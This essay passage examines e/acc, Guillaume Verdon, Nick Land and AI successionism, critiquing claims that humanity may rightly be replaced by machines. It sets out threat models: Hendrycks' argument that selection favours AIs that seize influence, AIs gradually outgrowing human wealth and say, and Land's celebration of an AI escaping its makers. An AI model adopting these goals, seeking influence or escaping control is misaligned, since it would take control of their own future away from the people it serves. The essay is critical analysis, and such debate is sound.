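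Energy use is certainly harder to fake than happiness, but it can rise through waste. If a government built a power station in the desert and connected it to ten thousand electric heaters, this would count as an advance for civilisation. An LED bulb gives as much light as an old filament bulb for roughly a sixth of the electricity, so a town that changed its bulbs would count as having gone backwards unless it used the saved electricity for something else. Verdon could reply that wasteful societies lose to those that use their energy for further growth, so over time energy use will track real ability. Perhaps it will, but that ability could serve any goal. A paperclip maximiser that enclosed the sun would reach Type II. A measure can be objective without measuring what matters, just as a patient's weight is objective but doctors do not try to maximise it.

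Verdon, posting as Jezos, applied a similar standard to charity. Mother Jones quotes a post in which he called donations "a waste" because a charity, unlike a corporation, is not a self-sustaining, growing organism. He recommended investing in start-ups instead. But a charity that buys mosquito nets may never grow, and its nets may still save the lives of the children who sleep under them, which is why people donated.

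Verdon has a better argument that doesn't need a cosmic will. He tells Fridman that civilisation must "grow or die", and the manifesto notes that most free energy lies beyond Earth. Life can outlast the sun only if it eventually leaves the solar system. But the sun has about five billion years left, so this is no reason to hurry AI in the 2020s. The argument also leaves open whether those who leave should be our descendants, machines or both.

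### Conscious machines and zombies

E/acc also aims to spread consciousness to the stars, and measuring energy use cannot show whether it has succeeded. Philosophers use the word "zombie" for a being that behaves like a conscious one but feels nothing. If zombies settled the galaxy instead of conscious beings, they could use just as much energy, but the project would have failed by e/acc's own standards. Bostrom, whom Torres quotes in Truthdig, counts the replacement of biological minds by machines that lack consciousness as one kind of existential catastrophe.

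The manifesto deals with this danger in one sentence, saying there is "no need to worry" about zombies because they will be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage against conscious forms of intelligence. It offers no evidence for this, and the claim is hard to reconcile with its earlier one that consciousness appears automatically at sufficient scale. If that were true, there would be no highly intelligent zombies to outcompete. If such zombies are possible, the survival of consciousness depends on whether conscious intelligences would in fact outcompete them.

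Selection acts on what a system does, so it cannot favour a conscious machine over an unconscious one that does the same things with the same energy. For conscious machines to win, consciousness would have to improve their performance in some way that no unconscious mechanism could match with as little energy. The best evidence that it might is that animals evolved consciousness, which suggests that it was useful to them. But evolution had to work with nerve cells and existing bodies. Machines built without those limits may not need consciousness, just as aircraft fly faster than birds without flapping their wings. If consciousness takes extra energy and an unconscious process can do the same job with less, thermodynamics would favour the unconscious machines.

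Future machines might still all be conscious, for reasons that nobody yet understands. But Verdon and Bayeslord want people to build them quickly and let competition determine which ones survive, and the mere possibility that they will be conscious isn't enough to justify that. If Verdon and Bayeslord are wrong, the competition they recommend could eliminate the consciousness they want to spread.

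### Human flourishing, and Land

The movement's post "What the F* is e/acc" sounds quite different. It sets out four goals, which Lex Fridman read to Verdon on his podcast. The first is to harness more energy, in the short term mainly through nuclear fission. The second is to increase "human flourishing" through policies that favour population growth and economic growth. The third is to create artificial general intelligence, which the post calls the greatest "force multiplier" in human history. The fourth is to develop transport to other planets and stars "so that humanity can spread beyond the earth".

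The post's call for more babies is good evidence that e/acc's founders wanted people to do well, at least for the foreseeable future. In the manifesto, which looks further ahead, Jezos and others call themselves post-humanists and say that the light of consciousness or intelligence "will have to be transduced" to non-biological substrates if it is to reach the stars. They call work on the technology for this one of the best ways to help civilisation grow. "Transduced" might mean moving human minds into machines, or building new minds and sending those. They do not say which, although the difference is enormous for human continuity.

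The two texts are compatible as long as human flourishing and the growth of intelligence go together, but neither explains what should happen if they conflict. The physics argument would favour whichever side captured more energy, while the goals in "What the F* is e/acc" would give people a reason to object. E/acc's lack of allegiance to biology is therefore indifference to what intelligence is made of. It becomes indifference to human continuity only if nothing else in e/acc gives humans priority. Verdon told Fridman that he expected humans who merge with AI to live alongside wholly non-biological machines, but this expectation doesn't give humans priority.

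A footnote in the manifesto credits Land with emphasising that capitalism is a form of intelligence. The manifesto says adaptation is heading towards a limit, the "technocapital singularity", a phrase from the opening of "Meltdown". Verdon also talks about "hyperstition", the CCRU's word for an idea that helps to make itself true, and wants "deterritorialization in the space of ideas". Like Land, he regards regulation as an obstacle to a process more intelligent than the people trying to control it.

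Verdon differs from Land most over the purpose of the process. Land valued intelligence for its own sake, left consciousness out, and treated human needs as an obstacle. Verdon talks about the "preciousness of consciousness" and the growth of civilisation, and he tells his followers that they have far more control over the future than they think. He also uses thermodynamics to present the process as a natural one that produced us and deserves our gratitude, whereas Land never thought it had to deserve anything.

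Land has nevertheless expressed support for e/acc. By his theory, he has no reason to mind its optimism about humans, since engineers who build the machines to help humans flourish speed up the loop as much as those who build them for the machines' own sake.

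## The charge of successionism and the replies, 2023 to 2026

In December 2022 a Twitter user asked Verdon whether the consciousness that e/acc wants to preserve could be non-human. He replied "Yes. Correct" and added that he was personally working on moving it into inorganic matter. Émile Torres, who had already criticised e/acc's use of physics, quotes the exchange in the Truthdig article *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* and concludes that e/acc belongs to a "pro-extinctionist" current in Silicon Valley.

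The charge reached the general press a year later. Ellen Huet raised it in Bloomberg, and Business Insider claimed in a headline, reproduced in Language Log's *Effective X* (2023), that the movement "doesn't care if humans are replaced by AI" as long as its members make money from it. Emmett Shear, who had briefly run OpenAI, said that effective altruists and effective accelerationists were mostly the same people and disagreed only about "whether or not humanity getting wiped out is a problem."

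Shear's remark is unfair in one respect, because the two groups also disagreed about the facts. Torres reported in Truthdig that Verdon put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at "zero or near zero". That estimate doesn't show whether he would mind such a catastrophe. But Verdon also told Fridman that the future is too chaotic for anyone to estimate the probability of doom. If so, he cannot know that it is near zero.

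Other members of the movement denied the charge outright. Garry Tan wrote that e/acc did not mean replacing humans with robots, and that more technology would bring more humans as well as more AIs. The e/acc newsletter also denied wanting to get rid of humans, stating that "Human flourishing is one of our core values!" Torres suspects that this was marketing, since another issue of the newsletter describes e/acc as not "human-centric". Both statements could be sincere, though, because someone can value human flourishing and still not mind if other beings replace humans.

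In a 2023 interview that Torres quotes, Verdon explained why he did not mind the prospect of humans being replaced. He said that people favour their family, tribe, nation and finally "team human", but that no team is certain to win forever. He added that humans are badly adapted to space, so some other form of life will reach the stars. That is a good reason to send machines to other planets, but not to let them replace humans on Earth.

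### What would make a successor acceptable

The blogger Scott Alexander took the question more seriously than most of e/acc's critics. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), he admits he could take either side, depending on what the AIs were like, and tells two stories to show why.

Alexander describes two possible futures. In the first, AIs resemble people but are cleverer. They live peacefully beside humans, some of whom merge with them, and then the AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy. They have political quarrels, build monuments and make art that would baffle us. Humans stay on Earth or gradually die out. In the second, a paperclip maximiser kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. It is not conscious, and it destroys all records of human history because they are made of useful atoms. Alexander expects something in between, so he asks which features would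 make the difference.

Alexander puts consciousness first, since losing it might mean losing everything of value. Any mind clever enough to outcompete us might be conscious, but he notes that consciousness in humans seems closely linked to brain waves, and existing AIs have nothing like them. He would also want the successors to be distinct individuals. Millions of copies of a model already run at once, but if they worked together they might be more like a hive mind than a nation. Finally, he would want them to care about art, science and philosophy. A paperclip maximiser would study physics because it helps it make paperclips, but it would have no use for music, which may be a by-product of how human brains happen to work.

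Alexander would be uneasy even about an AI that met all these conditions. He imagines a fleet of advanced aliens, conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, coming to kill humanity and take the Earth. We have one chance to stop them. Alexander thinks nearly everyone would take it, including Google's co-founder Larry Page, who in 2015 had called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life. He adds that nobody would call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He concludes that beings who would kill us for our resources are less superior than they think. He would be most willing to accept successors that respected people's rights to life, liberty and property, and did not replace us by force.

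He does not expect such AIs to appear by default. Making a successor to be proud of would take the same kind of work as making one people could trust with decisions about humanity's fate. This argument works against Verdon because it does not depend on loyalty to biology. Anyone who sincerely wants conscious and admirable successors has a reason to want that work finished first, but Verdon leaves the outcome to competition.

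Alexander's last condition is weaker than it looks, because an AI could respect everyone's rights and still leave people with no influence over anything, just by being better at earning money than they are.

### Wolves, dogs and owners

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2023, Fridman asked Verdon whether he was worried that AI would replace humans. Verdon answered that people would most likely augment themselves with AI, as they already do with phones. He said augmented humans would coexist with AI "not anchored to anything biological", and that trade would align the two, as it aligns companies now. He conceded that "we may dilute ourselves", meaning that many workers would be AIs, but expected people to accept this because growth would make them richer.

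Fridman then raised an argument by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks points out that evolution needs only variation, some way of passing traits on, and differences in how well the variants spread. AIs meet all three conditions. A company that waits for a manager to approve every decision will lose to one whose AI decides in seconds, so competition will push companies and armies to hand over more control to AIs. The AIs that spread will be the ones that are good at gaining and keeping influence, even if nobody wanted them to have those traits.

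Verdon accepted that AIs are evolving but replied that people do the selecting, since companies run the models that customers find useful and switch off the rest. He compared this to how people turned wolves into dogs, and said it was not clear to him that pure AI would outcompete humans and AI together.

The comparison fairly describes the AI market in 2023, but it is less reassuring about what buyers select, because customers choose what pleases them, which may not be good for them. Verdon himself complains that people could scroll until they decay on TikTok, which won its users in a free market. He also says that whoever deploys an AI should be liable for the harm it does, which would make companies careful up to a point. But a company worth $10 billion cannot pay for a trillion dollars of damage, and people killed in a catastrophe cannot collect compensation.

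A more basic difficulty is that people kept control of dog breeding for thousands of years because they owned everything the dogs needed. But if AIs can own property and spend money, they become customers too, and the market will also select for whatever is useful to them.

Suppose that people own 90 per cent of all wealth and AIs own 10 per cent. If human wealth grows by 3 per cent a year and AI wealth by 20 per cent, people will be about 80 per cent richer after 20 years, but their share will have fallen to 30 per cent. After 40 years they will be more than three times as rich as at the start, but their share will be 2 per cent. Nobody will have stolen anything, and Alexander's condition about force will have been met throughout. But if spending follows wealth, people will account for only about 2 per cent of spending and so have little say over which AIs survive.

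Humans might live very well on that 2 per cent, provided that the AIs continue to respect human property. Filan (2026), in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, discusses this question with Assadi, the chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories. One reason for hope is that AIs with property of their own would want property to be secure, and seizing what humans own would set a precedent that could be turned against them. That would deter the AIs only if they believed that their own property might be seized next. The interview also discusses a much less hopeful case, that of the British settlers in Tasmania, who respected one another's property but took the Tasmanians' land.

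Verdon's reply to Hendrycks therefore depends on his claim that humans will remain useful partners, which Alexander doubts. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the same program playing alone, but now the human adds nothing. Alexander also doubts that people will merge with AI in time to matter. Surgeons could have implanted swords and guns in people's arms, but nobody wanted that. Rewiring a brain to keep up with AI would be far harder, and by the time anyone could do it, AIs working alone would probably be ahead.

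Chess is a narrow game, and people may stay useful for longer in work that depends on knowing what other people want. But Verdon also told Fridman that the world will converge on whatever arrangement "leads to maximal growth". If that arrangement did not need humans, his principle would imply a future without them.

### Death as renewal

Near the end of the interview, Fridman asked Verdon whether mortality was "a feature or a bug". Verdon called himself "for death", though he would like people to live longer. He said that an immortal king would be a problem and that companies that last forever stop adapting. In his view, "companies, empires, people, everything" must die at some point to make room for youth and novelty. He did not think he was an optimum that needed to stick around, and he expected better versions to follow.

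This is a reasonable view of individual deaths, and many people who love humanity share it. When a king dies, his subjects get a new king and the country carries on. But if humanity as a whole died, there would be no younger humans to benefit. Verdon did not say that his view applied to the species, but "everything" seems to include it, and nothing else in his answer makes an exception.

### Accelerate or die

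In the years that followed, Verdon talked more about political power, but humans did not become more central to his view. In December 2024, Reason interviewed him for *Guillaume Verdon*, about whether Americans need a "Second Amendment for AI", by analogy with their right to bear arms. Reason introduced him with a post in which he tells rival developers that they are building a god in the human image, while e/acc builds "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us".

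Verdon explained his view at greater length in an interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, released in July 2026. Hsu asked what he would say to someone who accepts the physics but feels that nothing could compensate for the disappearance of humans. Verdon answered that evolution biases every creature towards its own genes, and that people should set that bias aside and look at the whole. He wanted a "substrate-agnostic" morality, and hoped that people would align their culture with the survival of machines as well as align machines with people.

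As with Land's values, the origin of a preference does not discredit it. Verdon's own preference for whatever persists and grows presumably evolved too.

He mainly argued that humans will either stay as they are and die out as the world changes around them, or change quickly enough to keep up and lose their resemblance to what they were. He expected them to change through faster biological evolution with AI's help, through wearable devices and implants, and through a full merger with machines. He also expected entirely synthetic beings with no link to humans. He said "I'm just at peace with all these paths" and told Hsu that nobody has the power to stop them. He said people can avoid causing unnecessary suffering on the way.

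The slogan he uses for this, "accelerate or die", had already appeared on a banner at a rave his company co-sponsored. The Independent reports that Grimes agreed to play there, in what she called "enemy territory". The slogan conflates two timescales. Humans will certainly evolve or die out over a million years, but it does not follow that they must transform themselves within decades. They would need to do so only if they had to compete with something that changes that fast, and the only such thing in sight is the AI that Verdon wants to build.

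Much of the interview is friendlier to humans than his critics would expect. He called biology "totally underexplored", pointed out that a brilliant brain runs on 20 watts, and hoped that AI would lengthen human lives. He told Hsu that people need not leave their brains behind. He wanted humans and AIs to be symbiotic, with neither a parasite on the other. He had also softened on government and now thought some central control might be useful.

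But by 2026 Verdon had moved closer to Land on the question of what matters most. In 2023 he spoke of the preciousness of consciousness. In 2026 he still called living matter precious, but he told his interviewers that a civilisation's total intelligence was "the ultimate good", and that one could calculate this total by multiplying the civilisation's energy use by the intelligence it gets from each watt. This measure improves on energy use alone because it counts efficiency as progress, but it still leaves out consciousness. Verdon also asked what suffering is "from a physics standpoint", and said it was not an objective thing. He called himself "Landian" in believing that capitalism is literally a form of artificial intelligence.

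### From one movement to a wider debate

By 2025 critics were treating successionism as an ideology with many sources, of which e/acc was one. Torres had already collected earlier examples. In 1989 Hans Moravec described himself as someone who "cheerfully concludes that the human race is in its last century". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that succession to AI is inevitable and that people should not resist it. The philosopher Derek Shiller goes further, arguing that if we could make artificial creatures with better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction so that they could have the planet's resources.

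Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, examines why such views spread and sets aside whether they are true. People who build AI usually know the arguments that it could be disastrous, but they also want to think of themselves as good, and this conflict is uncomfortable. Kulveit thinks that ideas that relieve this discomfort will spread through the industry whether or not they are true, and that successionism relieves it very well. If AI is humanity's child, or the next stage of evolution, then its builders are heroes and nobody needs to grieve. He lists the manifesto's passage on thermodynamics among the ideology's raw materials.

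One commenter objected that it is bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering them, and that someone could write much the same essay about the appeal of AI safety. The objection is fair, since a comforting belief may still be true. Kulveit does give some direct counterarguments in an appendix. The best is that successionists defend the modest claim that some handover might one day be desirable, then act as if they had defended the much bolder claim that whatever handover happens by default will be good. He also argues that humans, individually and together, could become far wiser. It would be very different for a wiser humanity to hand over the world after long thought than to lose it in a commercial race.

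Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, defends the idea of humanity choosing to hand over to AI. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium in New York on the "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. Sigal Samuel, who attended along with staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, describes the event in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella told the audience that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is a torch that carries its flame. Shouldn't we let AI carry the flame, he asked, if it could take it further and have experiences better than any of ours?

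His image supports less than he wants, because one torch can light another without going out. To justify replacement, he would have to show that humans and their successors could not coexist, or that humans would waste what the successors could use better. Shiller at least argues for the second claim. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that he was content for humans not to survive, because AIs learn from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. But libraries also preserve human writing, and their survival would be little consolation if everyone died.

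Samuel replies that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us." This is a good answer to anyone who ranks species from a cosmic perspective, but it cannot settle a conflict with conscious machines, because they would be valuable to themselves. Samuel also thinks it is a mistake to defend humans exactly as they are, since people have always changed themselves. She calls for a humanism that helps people judge which changes are worth making.

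Land's audience grew over the same period. It now included Hsu, who visited him in Shanghai, as well as the young AI workers he addressed in San Francisco. In *China, Acceleration, and Nick Land*, Hsu discusses the visit with Matt Southey, who wrote a doctoral thesis on Land and now edits for an AI safety organisation. Southey's career suggests that people can be interested in Land without sharing his goals.

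Musk is the hardest of the well-known figures to classify. At his birthday party in 2015 he told Page that he was pro-human, and in late 2023 he posted that the real battle was between "the extinctionists and the humanists". But he also founded Neuralink to connect brains to computers. In October 2026 he posted about humanity as a "biological bootloader", and people disagreed over whether this was an endorsement or a forecast. A bootloader is a program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system. In 2014 Musk had used the same metaphor to express a fear, saying he hoped humans were not merely the bootloader for digital superintelligence. The metaphor gives humans a minor role, but it doesn't imply that this is good or that humans will disappear, since a bootloader stays on the machine.

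### Replacement or transformation

In October 2026 Torres distinguished two ways humanity might be replaced. Separate AIs could take our place, or we could transform ourselves into beings that are no longer human. The distinction is useful because people who reject the first often welcome the second. In the earlier Truthdig article, Torres had complained that many opponents of "human extinction" count any conscious descendants as human, so *Homo sapiens* could disappear without what they would call human extinction. Torres puts Musk in this group and says Musk worries about what will replace us rather than whether we will be replaced.

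Land's statements about values favor replacing humans rather than transforming them. He celebrates the prospect of an AI that escapes its makers and converts the Earth, with no human descendants taking part. His writing of the 1990s is less clear, because its cyborgs might be transformed humans. Verdon's statements describe both transformation and replacement. Implants and engineered genes would transform people, while the synthetic beings he described to Hsu would be separate from them. His 2022 remark about moving consciousness into inorganic matter could mean either.

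Human continuity includes our descendants, and it can survive some kinds of transformation. Verdon's example is a colony on Mars, where settlers might alter their children's genes to suit the lower gravity instead of waiting for natural selection to kill those who could not cope. Those children would still have human parents and presumably a human upbringing. It is harder to call it survival if a company scans a customer's brain, builds a much-improved version and sells it as the customer's heir. The important questions are how much people keep and whether they chose the change, and neither can be settled by a rule about species.

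A common objection is that Torres counts people who want humans and posthumans to live side by side as if they favoured extinction. Torres replies with a prediction that posthumans would have no reason to keep an inferior species, so ordinary humans would be pushed aside and probably disappear. That may be correct. But someone who supports a new motorway because he expects the village beside it to survive does not favour the village's destruction, even if he turns out to be wrong. He has made a bad forecast, or been careless if he never looked into it.

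Verdon can be accused of carelessness because he has himself described what could go wrong. He told Hsu that the greatest danger is a huge gap in capabilities, since a far more capable party can predict the other and completely dominate it. He was thinking of companies and countries, and his remedy is to spread AI as widely as possible. That would narrow the gap between people who own AIs, but not the gap between people and the AIs themselves, which he hopes will keep growing.
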